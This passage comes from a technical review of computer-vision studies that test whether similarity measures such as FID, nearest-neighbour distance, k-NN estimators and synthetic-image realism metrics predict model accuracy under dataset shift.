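| Natural images and 13 million renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |

CLIP recognised fewer than half as many renditions when its training data contained none as when it was trained on the random sample. Renditions alone were enough to restore the accuracy. The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, but a mixture of natural images and renditions, with no images labelled ambiguous, did slightly better. CLIP also kept a roughly constant fraction of its accuracy, about 0.4 on most rendition sets, when the researchers varied the training set from 4 million to 57 million images. They expect the same at larger scales.

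Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that this result "directly challenges" their 2023 paper. The measurements don't conflict, since removing the closest pictures reduces performance only slightly when millions of other sketches and paintings remain, but removing nearly all of them reduces it a lot. The interpretation changes because the 2023 experiment had left most of the style in place. CLIP can apparently use sketches of cats to recognise sketches of dogs. If so, the presence of the style matters more than the closest individual picture, and nearest-neighbour similarity is only a rough measure of that presence because it mixes style with subject.

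The model did learn something about renditions from photographs. It still recognised 17.8% of the renditions, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

### Similarity and alignment

The CLIP experiments tested models without further training. For fine-tuned models, as noted earlier, Teterwak and colleagues found that similarity to the pretraining images predicts accuracy only weakly, and that the pretrained model's match between an image and its correct class name predicts it much better. They call the corresponding explanations the image similarity hypothesis and the alignment hypothesis. The two scores are

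similarity score = cos(f(I), f(Iₖ))

alignment score = cos(f(I), g(T))

Here, I is the test image, Iₖ is its closest match in LAION-400M, T is a caption with the correct class name, such as "a photo of a dog", and f and g are CLIP's image and text networks. Both scores come from the model before fine-tuning.

Teterwak and colleagues discarded images from five benchmarks if their alignment scores were below 0.15, because many of these had wrong labels, or above 0.4, because these often had the class name written in the picture. They then split the remaining images at an alignment score of 0.21. They also split the benchmarks at a similarity of 0.86. The alignment columns give results for CLIPood, one of the strongest fine-tuning methods they tested.

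| Benchmark | High alignment | Low alignment | High similarity | Low similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 97.7% | 87.2% | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| VLCS | 92.5% | 80.7% | 74.8% | 77.4% |
| OfficeHome | 90.9% | 63.9% | 86.8% | 78.3% |
| DomainNet | 78.9% | 33.9% | 61.4% | 55.3% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 63.5% | 19.9% | 60.6% | 42.9% |

On average, accuracy was 84.7% on the high-alignment images and 57.1% on the low-alignment ones, a gap of 27.6 points. The average gap between high- and low-similarity images was 6.3 points, though the alignment and similarity thresholds may divide the images in different proportions. The similarity gap was 17.7 points on wildlife pictures and small on PACS. On VLCS, accuracy was slightly lower on the more similar images.

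The comparison favours alignment because the alignment score uses the correct label, and CLIP is likely to misclassify an image that is far from its correct caption. Even without fine-tuning, the pretrained model scored 79.0% on the high-alignment images and 48.1% on the others. Alignment therefore partly measures the pretrained model's own accuracy. Some of the gap also reflects images that are hard for any model, since a model that was also trained on the target domain scored 91.0% on the high-alignment images and 75.8% on the others.

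Fine-tuning changed little, which is the more informative result. The pretrained model misclassified 160 of the low-alignment PACS images. Fine-tuning with CLIPood corrected 62 of these errors and introduced 15 new ones. Among the high-alignment images, it corrected 70 errors and introduced 179. This supports the view that accuracy on these benchmarks comes mostly from pretraining.

Yet in an appendix, Teterwak and colleagues report that similarity between target images and their closest source images correlates strongly with accuracy. They suggest this is because source images carry the task's labels, whereas a similar-looking web picture may have an unhelpful caption. The result is evidence that similarity to the source can matter, even though photographs are the easiest style in PACS and the furthest from their sources by FID.

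The evidence for this relation is limited because Teterwak and colleagues show it only for OfficeHome and did not vary the source images to see whether accuracy changed. The relation could arise because ordinary-looking objects are both easier to recognise and more likely to have a close match among the source images. Teterwak and colleagues also caution that similarity to the source does not fully explain performance, since models with no source training already do well.

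### Predicting the responses of neurons

Some of the most favourable evidence for closest-match distance comes from neuroscience. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in the visual cortex of seven macaques over 109 sessions, using 8,233 different images in total. For each session, they fitted a linear model to predict each neuron's firing rate from the image features extracted by a pretrained network.

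They then held out images by hue, contrast, saturation, intensity or colour temperature. For example, they trained on three quarters of the images and tested on the quarter with the highest contrast. In other splits they held out the lowest quarter or a band in the middle, which gave 15 splits per session. When they held out the highest quarter, the models kept between 20% and 66% of the predictive performance they had on a random quarter, depending on the network and the attribute.

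Across all splits and sessions, closest cosine distance had a Spearman ρ of −0.45 with predictive performance. The only two alternatives tested, MMD and a classifier-based distance similar to the proxy A-distance, correlated less strongly with performance. In another experiment, the researchers sorted the images by cosine distance from a randomly chosen one and held out the furthest, and ρ was −0.49. That result is less surprising, because they built the splits with the same kind of distance they were testing.

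A correlation of −0.45 is moderate, and much of the variation in performance has other causes. Some of that variation may come from differences between sessions, since the correlation pools 1,635 splits involving different neurons and images. The experiment also differs from most tests of domain shift because all the images are naturalistic pictures from one collection and the output is a firing rate instead of a class. Still, Madan and colleagues compared the distances on the same splits, so their result suggests that distance to the nearest training image can predict performance better than distance between whole distributions.

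### A counterexample from radar images

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* that nearest-neighbour distance can rank two datasets in the wrong order. They trained networks to recognise ten types of object in simulated radar images that they had badly degraded with random noise. The noise helped the networks generalise to real radar images.

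For each test image, they measured the distance to the nearest training image using the network's features. They called a test image an outlier if this distance was above a threshold that only 1% of the training images exceed. The table gives the range over four of their networks.

| Test images | Share of outliers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | High |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | Lower than on the simulated images |
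| Real, from a much higher angle | 82–96% | Reduced |

The simulated images had far more outliers than the real images from similar angles, yet the networks classified them better. This is probably because the simulated images were clean, which made them unlike the training images but also made the objects easier to recognise. Caltech's plain backgrounds had made Fréchet distance misleading in much the same way. Comparing individual images instead of whole sets doesn't solve this problem, because a test image can differ from every training image in a way that makes it easier to classify.

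Images from the higher angle fitted the usual expectation better, since many were outliers and accuracy was lower. But the network with the most outliers on these images was also the most accurate of the four. Rainey and colleagues concluded that outlier detection cannot replace measuring performance. They could check accuracy on only three shifted datasets, so their results show that the measure can fail, but not how often.

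### Objects and backgrounds

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) report in *How Far Is Too Far?* that recognition declines steadily as the semantic distance between an object and the background in the same picture increases. This finding is not about the distance between training and test data.

They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other ImageNet scenes, after removing the original object from each scene. To measure how unrelated the new object was to the scene, they compared its class with that of the removed object. The last layer of an ImageNet classifier has a vector of weights for each class, and they based the distance on the cosine between the two classes' vectors, averaged over ten classifiers. The distance is small when a bird replaces another bird and large when it replaces a television.

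They tested 35 models on about 954,000 of these pictures. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points from the most related to the least related pairs, with falls of 9 to 19 points across models. The average fall was still 9.9 points after they allowed for the position and size of the objects and for the difficulty of particular cut-outs and scenes. In 76 of the 260 backgrounds, however, accuracy tended to rise with distance, more often in human environments than in nature.

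Bersch and colleagues offer a useful comparison of ways to measure distance, though their results don't show that a model does worse on datasets further from its training data. They recalculated the distances between classes in two ways, both using DINOv2 features. First, they trained a linear classifier on the features and compared its class vectors. By this measure, accuracy fell by 10.2 points from the nearest pairs of classes to the furthest. Second, they found each image's closest match in the other class and averaged the similarities. By this measure, accuracy fell at first but then rose, ending 2.2 points above its starting value.

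The features were the same, so the difference came from how the researchers used them. A trained classifier's weights emphasise the features that separate classes, while plain cosine similarity also counts features that are irrelevant to the decision. If the same is true between datasets, some of the weak results for nearest-neighbour similarity may come from counting irrelevant features rather than from looking for the closest match.

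## Training on one dataset and testing on another

Benchmarks like PACS deliberately combine images in different styles. Datasets collected by separate teams for their own purposes differ in less obvious ways, such as the camera, location, objects in view and labelling rules. To study these differences, researchers train a model on each dataset and test it on all the others. They can then check whether scores are higher when the distance between the training and test datasets is smaller.

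Some of these studies test the source model directly on the target. Others first fine-tune it, training it further on labelled target images, and then measure how much the source training helped. The two kinds of results need to be considered separately, because fine-tuning can correct much of what the model learned wrongly from the source.

### Driving scenes

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, trained a car detector from scratch on 3,000 daytime street images from each of three collections: KITTI, Cityscapes and BDD (Berkeley Deep Drive). They scored it by average precision, which is higher when the detector finds more of the cars with fewer false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

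| Tested on | Trained on KITTI | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on BDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Cityscapes | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| BDD | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

A detector trained on BDD scored 0.67 on KITTI, but one trained on KITTI scored only 0.25 on BDD. A symmetric distance between the datasets gives the same prediction in both directions. The best single prediction is 0.46, which is off by 0.21 each way.

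Part of this asymmetry comes from the labels. KITTI's labellers marked only cars at least 25 pixels high, so the KITTI images contain 11,671 labelled cars and the BDD images 31,384. A detector trained on KITTI learns from fewer cars and hardly any distant ones, and loses points for missing distant cars in BDD. But labelling can't be the whole explanation. When Liu and colleagues tested the detectors on simulated scenes, where they knew how far away each car was, detectors trained on other data did worse on near cars as well as distant ones. Cityscapes, which also labels small cars, shows a similar asymmetry with BDD (0.66 one way and 0.42 the other). Liu and colleagues suggest that BDD is the better source because its images come from many different cameras.

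They also measured KID between the datasets and describe it as roughly consistent with generalisation, apart from the asymmetry. This is weak evidence that KID predicts generalisation, since they report no correlation and their examples all involve computer-generated images. For instance, detectors trained on the generated set furthest from the others performed worst on real streets.

A more controlled test used the same simulated scenes, rendered through different simulated cameras. Detectors trained on images from raw monochrome sensors performed almost as well on images from raw colour sensors, and vice versa. Changing the bit depth of monochrome images had a larger effect. Detectors scored 0.79 when trained and tested at the same bit depth, but 0.62 when trained on 8-bit images and tested on 10-bit ones, and 0.72 in the other direction. The effect of a changed camera therefore depends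 on what the detector relies on, and a viewer might not guess it from the pictures.

A newer study finds the same asymmetry with a different detector. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, trained on Cityscapes, BDD and two large collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Objects365. Under a stricter version of average precision, training on BDD gave 0.275 on Cityscapes, while training on Cityscapes gave 0.025 on BDD. (The paper's commentary states this pair the other way round, but the headings of its table and its abstract support the order given here.)

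Detectors trained on everyday photographs scored 0.18 on average when tested on driving scenes, while those trained on driving scenes averaged only 0.04 on everyday photographs. Training on Objects365, which isn't a driving dataset, gave a score of 0.268 on Cityscapes, almost as high as training on the driving dataset BDD. Everyday photographs probably transfer better because they include streets, whereas driving footage doesn't include indoor scenes such as kitchens. Differences in the label lists explain little of the gap, because Chakraborty and colleagues scored only the classes that both datasets label. Converting the detector's other labels to the closest equivalent in the target dataset raised no score by more than 0.036.

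They did not measure a distance between the datasets, but they asked 78 people whether pairs of images came from the same dataset, and 84% of the answers were right. People can evidently see the differences between these datasets, but we cannot tell from a visible difference which of two datasets is better to train on.

### Comparing datasets neuron by neuron

A symmetric distance can still help rank candidate sources for a single target. *Visual DNA* (Ramtoula, Gadd and colleagues, 2023) tested several distances this way and got some of the best results for direct testing.

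Their own measure starts by passing all the images in a dataset through a pretrained network, whose weights stay fixed. For each neuron, they build a histogram of how strongly it responds across all positions in all images. The set of histograms is the dataset's "DNA", short for distributions of neuron activations. They compare two datasets A and B by computing the optimal transport distance between the two histograms of each neuron, then averaging over the N neurons:

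d(A, B) = (1/N) Σₙ Σₖ |Fₙᴬ(k) − Fₙᴮ(k)|

Here Fₙᴬ(k) is the share of neuron n's responses to dataset A that fall in bin k or below. Suppose a histogram has three bins, and a neuron's responses are split evenly between the first two bins for A and the last two for B. The cumulative shares are 0.5, 1 and 1 for A, and 0, 0.5 and 1 for B. The differences add up to 1, because responses have to move one bin on average to turn A's histogram into B's.

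The measure treats neurons separately, so it ignores how they vary together, which the Fréchet distance accounts for with a covariance matrix, but it needs far fewer images. In a comparison of COCO with ADE20K, another collection of varied scenes, the measure stabilised after about 400 images, while the Fréchet distance needed about 10,000.

Ramtoula and colleagues then took another team's published results for a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. That team had trained the network on each of seven datasets and tested it on all seven. The scores are in mIoU (mean intersection over union), the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes, on a scale of 0 to 100. They ranged from 0.2, for a network trained on Cityscapes and tested on indoor scenes, to 69.7, for one trained on Mapillary's street scenes and tested on Cityscapes.

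For each target, they ranked the sources once by distance and once by actual score. The error is the average difference in mIoU between the sources at the same rank in the two lists. If three sources score 60, 58 and 20, swapping the first two gives an error of 1.3 points, while swapping the last two gives 25.3. Misordering two sources that are about equally good therefore adds little to the error. The table gives the errors for three feature networks.

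| Network that supplied the features | Fréchet distance | Neuron by neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Mugs (self-supervised) | 1.66 | 0.76 |
| Segmentation network trained on all seven datasets | 9.63 | 9.40 |
| Segmentation network trained on the target's domain | 13.9 | 6.85 |

Random rankings had an average error of 14.93. With Mugs features, both distances did far better, and comparing neuron by neuron roughly halved an already small error. Changing the features had a much larger effect. With features from a segmentation network trained on the target's domain, the Fréchet distance was hardly better than random ranking.

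This is surprising, because features learned for the task would seem the most relevant to it. The researchers suggest that these features are too specialised to capture differences between domains. They also took features from only the last layer of the segmentation networks, which may have contributed to the result.

The small error of 0.76 may not be typical of other tasks. Four of the seven datasets show driving scenes, so a measure that only separated these from the other three would avoid many of the worst mistakes. All seven rankings also use the same seven datasets.

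### Thirty-eight inspection tasks

A larger study of direct transfers found nearly the opposite. Margraf, Cui and Hähner (2026), in *Have I Solved This Before?*, collected 38 image datasets from industrial inspection, with defects such as fuzzballs on fabric, faults in knitted carbon fibre and damaged metal. For each dataset, an evolutionary algorithm had produced a short program of image filters that marks the defective pixels, by repeatedly altering candidate programs and keeping the better ones. Applying each program to the other 37 datasets gave 1,406 transfers.

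They scored each transfer by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the model marks the defects perfectly and 0 when its marks are unrelated to them. To measure similarity, they averaged the ResNet-50 features of a sample of images from each dataset and took the cosine between the averages. They also compared the datasets on five simpler properties, including texture and edge density.

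Cosine similarity of the ResNet features was the best single predictor of the score, but a poor one. For programs of average quality, Pearson r was 0.153 and Spearman ρ was 0.220. Similarity accounted for 2.3% of the variation in scores. Combining all six similarity measures with the program's score on its own dataset accounted for 4%, or 5% for the best programs. Most of the correlations were statistically significant, but with 1,406 transfers even a very weak correlation can be significant.

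The correlation was somewhat stronger (r = 0.292) among the most similar pairs of datasets, those with a ResNet similarity of at least 0.8. Margraf and colleagues conclude that similarity may help find a starting point for evolving a new program, but can't reliably predict how well an existing one will transfer.

Several differences between the studies could explain why distance predicted transfer so much better in *Visual DNA*. The segmentation datasets all show everyday scenes with many of the same objects, whereas a fuzzball on fabric and a scratch on metal are different things to detect, even if the surfaces look alike. The filter programs are also much simpler than neural networks and fit their own dataset closely, and those that did better on it tended to transfer slightly worse. Finally, the correlation pools all 38 targets, so it also reflects how hard each target is, which doesn't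 affect a ranking of sources for a single target.

### Gains after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also trains the model on target labels, which changes what a distance between domains has to predict. *Factors of Influence for Transfer Learning across Diverse Appearance Domains* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 2,000 fine-tuning experiments on 20 datasets. The datasets covered seven domains, including driving, aerial, underwater and indoor images, and four types of task: segmentation, object detection, depth estimation and locating body joints.

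Every network trained first on ImageNet. In the main experiments, it then trained on a source dataset and finally on a small part of the target, usually 150 images. The researchers compared its target score with that of a network that trained on the target directly after ImageNet. Changes in score are relative, so a rise from 50 to 55 is a gain of 10%. The table shows how often training on the source raised or lowered the target score by more than 2%.

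| Source compared with target | Helped | Hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain, same type of task | 69% | 17% |
| Same domain, different type of task | 43% | 37% |
| Different domain, same type of task | 14% | 55% |
| Different domain, different type of task | 5% | 79% |

A source dataset from the target's domain was much more likely to help than one that shared only the target's type of task. Training on a source from a different domain usually gave worse results than ImageNet training, which is a strong starting point.

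These domains are categories that the researchers assigned by hand. They also measured distance directly, by averaging the distance from each target image to the closest source image in the feature space of a segmentation network. This distance predicted the gain better than the size of the source dataset did, with a Kendall τ of 0.40 against 0.12. Kendall τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so distance ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and size about 56%.

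The researchers then tested whether the direction of the comparison matters. They limited every source dataset to 1,500 images so that its size could not affect the result, and changed only how they matched images between the two datasets.

| How images were matched | Kendall τ with gain |
|---|---|
| Each target image to its closest source image | 0.42 |
| Each source image to its closest target image | 0.06 |
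| Average of these two distances | 0.27 |
| One-to-one matching with the least total distance | 0.20 |

A good source therefore has images similar to each target image, and it matters little if the source also has many unrelated ones. Mensink and colleagues' rule is that the source should include the target's domain. Everyday photographs helped with driving and indoor scenes, but no driving or indoor source helped with everyday photographs. The detectors tested without fine-tuning showed the same pattern. This asymmetry also helps explain why nearest-neighbour distance can succeed where symmetric distances fail.

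Some of the apparent benefit of large datasets probably comes from their variety. Within a domain and task type, source datasets larger than the target dataset helped in 60% of experiments, and smaller ones helped in 5%. But when all sources had the same number of images, most of the patterns remained, and Mapillary, which includes roads on several continents, was still a better source than most other driving datasets.

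The distance measure may have had an advantage in these tests, because the network that supplied its features had been trained on several of the datasets being compared. The source dataset also had less effect when more target labels were available. A source that matched the target in both domain and task type helped in 33% of experiments with the full target training set, compared with 69% with fewer labels.

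### Predicting the gain and predicting the accuracy

The gain from a source and the final accuracy on the target can put datasets in different orders. Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, tried to predict both in more than 42,000 fine-tuning experiments. They define the relative gain as

(accuracy with pretraining − accuracy from scratch) / accuracy with pretraining

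If pretraining raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, the relative gain is 0.25. If it raises accuracy on an easier target from 90% to 95%, the relative gain is only about 0.05, although the final accuracy is higher.

In one set of experiments, only the domain changed. The targets were the DomainNet styles, which all have the same classes, and the source was either ImageNet or another style. In a second set, the task changed too. Networks were transferred from four large photograph collections to 12 targets, including aircraft, textures, aerial views and medical images. The table gives a version of Kendall τ that puts more weight on ranking the best results correctly. A positive value for a distance means that results were better on closer targets.

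| Measure | Gain, domain changes | Gain, domain and task change | Accuracy, domain changes | Accuracy, domain and task change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | −0.20 |
| KID | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.21 |
| Optimal transport between class averages | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| Distance to closest source image | 0.26 | 0.65 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| k-NN | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

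All the distances predicted the gain to some extent, and they did so at least as well when the task changed along with the domain. The differences between 0.52 and 0.59 are too small to interpret, because each DomainNet correlation is based on only five or six targets. But the distances predicted final accuracy weakly when only the domain changed, and their correlations with it had the wrong sign when the task changed as well.

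The sign is wrong because distance doesn't measure how hard the target task is. Ranking the 12 targets by how few classes they have gave a correlation of 0.55 with final accuracy, better than any of the distances. Sorkhei and colleagues also removed classes step by step from three target datasets, and closeness to ImageNet by most measures then had a strong negative correlation with accuracy. The reduced versions were evidently easier, but most measures placed them further from ImageNet. A company that uses FID to predict where a fine-tuned model will be most accurate could therefore do worse than by counting classes.

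No distance measure was best for every source dataset. When the task also changed, FID's correlation with the gain was 0.74 for networks pretrained on bird photographs and 0.39 for those pretrained on pictures of places. *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) likewise finds that how well two established transfer estimators work depends strongly on the source dataset.

The k-NN (k-nearest-neighbours) estimator in the last row measures how well a pretrained network's features classify the target's labelled training images, rather than a distance between datasets. It extracts the features before any fine-tuning, sets aside a fifth of the images, and classifies each of those by a vote among the 200 most similar images in the rest. The score is the share it classifies correctly. To predict the gain, the researchers compute the same score with an untrained network and put both scores into the formula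 above.

The estimator works well because it approximates the real task with little compute. It tests whether the features learned from the source already separate the target's classes, and it gives a lower score when there are many classes or they are hard to tell apart. It can also compare different networks on the same source and target. But it requires target labels and is designed for networks that will be fine-tuned, so it is useful for choosing a pretrained network but cannot predict how an existing model will do on unlabelled images.

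### Comparing how two datasets assign labels

OTDD, the transport distance that includes labels, partly accounts for how two datasets assign labels. *Slicing Wasserstein Over Wasserstein Via Functional Optimal Transport* (2025) cites experiments in which OTDD correlated strongly with the performance gap in transfer learning. Sun, Zhang and Watkins (2026) take a more direct approach in *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning*, comparing the classification rules learned from each dataset.

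Their Cross-Learning Score (CLS) is the average extra error from using the other dataset's rule:

CLS = ½[(source rule's error on target − target rule's error on target) + (target rule's error on source − source rule's error on source)]

If the source rule is wrong on 30% of target images and the target's own rule is wrong on 10%, the extra error is 20 points. If the extra error in the other direction is 10 points, the CLS is the average of the two, 0.15. Each rule is defined as the best possible one for its dataset, but the researchers estimate it by training ordinary classifiers.

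In simple cases, the CLS measures the angle between two decision boundaries. Suppose both datasets have the same inputs, spread equally in all directions around a centre, and each has noise-free labels split by a straight boundary through that centre. If the boundaries are θ degrees apart, the two labelling rules disagree on the points in two opposite wedges, which make up θ/180 of the total. Each rule is always right on its own dataset, so the CLS is also θ/180. It is 0.25 at 45 degrees and 1 at 180 degrees, where the boundary is the same but the labels are swapped. Any distance computed on the inputs alone is zero in all these cases.

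Sun and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. CLS ranked pairs of datasets perfectly by similarity in all seven settings, while the transport distance between inputs did not correlate with similarity in five. However, the comparison favours CLS because in most settings the researchers defined similarity by how closely the two rules agree, which is what CLS measures.

The evidence from real images is slight. One experiment tested pretraining on three other pairs of animals for a small dataset of dogs and wolves. Pretraining on another set of dogs and wolves cut the error by 5.0%, while cats and dogs raised it by 7.9% and horses and camels by 9.0%. CLS rated the first source as uncertain and the other two as harmful. These ratings are reasonable, but anyone could have chosen the same source from the names of the datasets. In a test on patient records from ten hospitals, CLS rated six hospitals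 as helpful and four as uncertain. Pooling their records with the target hospital's reduced the average error for all six helpful hospitals, but also for three of the four uncertain ones.

CLS also requires labels for both datasets and a classifier trained on each. One term in the score is the source classifier's error on the target, which is the very quantity to be predicted. CLS may help someone decide whether to combine two labelled datasets, but it can't predict accuracy on an unlabelled target. The default score also averages the two directions, which can hide an asymmetry. For example, the extra dog and wolf images helped on the small dataset, but pretraining on the small dataset raised the error on the larger one by 11%.

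## Synthetic images used in place of real ones

Developers who make images with 3D graphics software or an image generator can decide how realistic to make them, whereas people who collect photographs have limited control over how two datasets differ. Realism takes a lot of work, including detailed 3D models, materials and lighting, but many developers pursue it because they expect a model trained on more realistic images to do better on real ones. Synthetic images are a good way to test whether visual similarity matters, because a developer can make a scene look more real while keeping the same objects and labels.

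Variety in synthetic images competes with realism, because a developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between a few realistic scenes and many crude ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on detecting military vehicles in which adding simulated images to a few real ones helped, and making the simulated images more varied helped further.

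### Making a scene more realistic

An early experiment supported the idea that training on more realistic synthetic images helps. *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) trained networks to estimate the angle from which a car was photographed, using real photographs plus computer renderings of three qualities. Replacing simple surfaces with realistic metallic ones reduced the error on real photographs. Adding lights of random position, colour and strength reduced it further, but it also made the images more varied, as well as more realistic.

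Another result from the same paper suggests that variety in the training images helps. On photographs from the PASCAL collection, the median error was 16° for a network trained on PASCAL, 18° for one trained only on renderings and 29.5° for one trained on real street photographs from another collection. The street photographs were all taken from standing height, while the renderings showed cars from every side. There were also far more renderings, so variety may not be the only reason they led to a lower error than the street photographs.

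Radoynova, Pantze and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI*, trained networks on synthetic images rendered at three levels of realism and tested them on real photographs. The images show plates with six wells, in which a virus has left small holes, called plaques, in a layer of stained cells. The networks had to outline the wells and plaques. The last two columns give mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect result.

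| Training images | FID from real images | Wells | Plaques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 high realism | 103 | 0.956 | 0.228 |
| 1,000 medium realism | 146 | 0.212 | 0.263 |
| 1,000 low realism | 192 | 0.541 | 0.057 |
| 100 high realism | 108 | 0.917 | 0.259 |
| 100 medium realism | 147 | 0.288 | 0.192 |
| 100 low realism | 197 | 0.436 | 0.069 |
| 90 high realism, 10 real | 94 | 0.944 | 0.328 |
| 100 real | 0 | 0.982 | 0.374 |

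The most realistic renderings were clearly the best for wells, but the medium ones were worse than the crude ones, even though their FID was lower. For plaques, the crude renderings were the worst, and the most realistic and medium ones were each best at one dataset size. Radoynova and colleagues suggest that the medium renderings did well on plaques because their brightness gradients were closer to those of real photographs. The more realistic sets were also more diverse by the researchers' measure, so the experiment can't separate the effect of realism from that of diversity. In a set of 100 of the most realistic type of rendering, replacing ten with real photographs improved the plaque score more than adding 900 more renderings did.

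### Less realistic images that train better

Some changes make synthetic images less realistic but more useful. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) repainted generated images in the styles of other pictures, which made their FID worse. On a small version of ImageNet, networks trained only on synthetic images were most accurate when 80% of the images were repainted, and most robust to corruption when all of them were repainted.

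When synthetic images supplement real ones, their differences from the real images may also help. An exact copy of the real training set would have a distance of zero from it but add no information. In a retinal imaging experiment, *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric* (2025) found that FID was a good indicator of how much generated images helped, but the benefit shrank at the lowest FIDs, probably because the generator had memorised some of its small training set. The relation between FID and benefit was also different for generated images than for ordinary alterations of real ones.

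*Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for satellite and aerial mapping. The FID between the real training images and the test images was 2.1, and segmentation networks trained on those real images scored 76.5 out of 100. Adding generated images raised the FID to 21.3 but also raised the score to 77.6. Human judgements of realism were no more reliable. People rated one dataset 3.42 out of 5 and another 3.09, but the scores were 58.3 for the first and 66.2 for the second.

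### Twelve metrics on 21 datasets

These examples show that realistic images can be misleading, but not how often. *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve metrics using published results for 21 dataset variants. These come from seven benchmark families, which cover metal parts, street scenes, household objects, aircraft seen from above, crops and two sets of bowel polyps. The tasks are object detection, segmentation and estimating an object's position and orientation. In most cases, a model was trained on synthetic images and tested on real ones, but for the six street-scene variants it was the reverse.

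Eight of the metrics compare appearance. They include LPIPS, PSNR, FID and the cosine similarity of features from networks such as CLIP and DINOv3. The other four compare structure. One is SSIM, and the other three measure geometric correspondence using LoFTR, MASt3R or a combination called SuperPoint+LightGlue. These three find points in two images that seem to show the same spot, discard matches that don't fit a single change of camera position, and count the rest. A rendering might score well on correspondence and poorly on appearance if a car is in the right place but has the wrong paint, or the reverse if the paint and lighting are right but the car faces another way.

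When a synthetic image copied a particular real one, Bartkowiak and colleagues compared the two directly. Otherwise, they compared each real image with ten random synthetic ones and kept the best match. For each variant, they averaged these scores and computed a single FID. The scores required 87,880 image comparisons, but each correlation with performance uses only 21 data points.

LPIPS was the best appearance metric, with a Pearson r of 0.585, and LoFTR was the best structural one, with 0.545. Both correlations depended heavily on the four variants of DIMO, the family of metal parts. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.271 for LPIPS, to 0.160 for LoFTR and from 0.531 to −0.022 for MASt3R, and the best single metric was SSIM, at 0.338. The researchers found that appearance metrics tended to do better where lighting, weather or texture differed, and correspondence metrics where pose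 or layout differed. But the families differ in many ways at once, so this pattern doesn't establish the cause.

### How pooling inflates a correlation

Similarity can correlate strongly with model performance over several families of datasets even if the metric is useless within each family. Suppose three synthetic datasets for one task have similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the real images, and models trained on them score 42, 40 and 38. Three datasets for an easier task have similarities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and scores of 82, 80 and 78. Within each family, r is −1, so a developer who chose the most similar dataset for a task would get the worst results. Over all six datasets, r is 0.92, because the easier task happens to have the more similar images.

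Bartkowiak and colleagues therefore calculated separate correlations between and within families. The between-family value uses only the seven family averages. For the within-family value, they subtracted each family's average from its variants and left out the aircraft family, which has only one variant. The correspondence values below use the logarithm of the number of matches, so the pooled figures differ slightly from those above. SADGE is the researchers' combined score.

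| Metric | All variants | Between families | Within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.585 | 0.562 | 0.351 |
| LoFTR | 0.529 | 0.677 | 0.235 |
| MASt3R | 0.457 | 0.605 | 0.180 |
| SADGE | 0.834 | 0.893 | 0.524 |

The within-family column is the relevant one for choosing between synthetic datasets for a given task, because the training method and the real test images stay the same. In that column, LoFTR accounts for about 6% of the variation in performance and LPIPS for about 12%.

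The families also report performance in different units, such as average precision for detection and overlap for segmentation, and the researchers pooled the scores without rescaling them. A score of 0.6 may be poor in one unit and good in another, so some of the between-family correlation may depend on the choice of units.

### A combined score

SADGE combines appearance A, measured with DINOv3, and geometry G, the logarithm of the average number of MASt3R matches:

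SADGE = aG + bA + cGA

The geometry and appearance inputs are measured in standard deviations from their averages over the variants used for fitting. The researchers chose non-negative coefficients a, b and c to maximise the score's correlation with performance. The product GA lets the effect of one kind of similarity on the score depend on the other. Scaled so that c is 1, the fitted coefficients are about 0.62 for a and 0.59 for b. A dataset one standard deviation above average on both inputs then scores 2.21, while one that is one standard deviation above average on geometry and one below on appearance scores −0.97.

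But a dataset one standard deviation below average on both kinds of similarity gets a score of −0.21, higher than the dataset that is good on geometry, because two negative inputs multiply to a positive number. This makes little sense as a description of useful data. For 14 of the 21 variants, there is at least one kind of similarity that could increase without raising the score.

SADGE's correlation of 0.834 comes from the same data used to fit its coefficients. Equally flexible combinations of two appearance metrics reached at most 0.641, and those of two geometric metrics at most 0.558, which is some evidence that SADGE's two inputs complement each other. However, the researchers compared 16 formulas and 32 pairs of metrics on these 21 variants, which makes a high correlation easier to find by chance. When they put similarity and performance on a common scale within each family, SADGE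 reached 0.586, hardly better than the 0.556 of DINOv2 alone.

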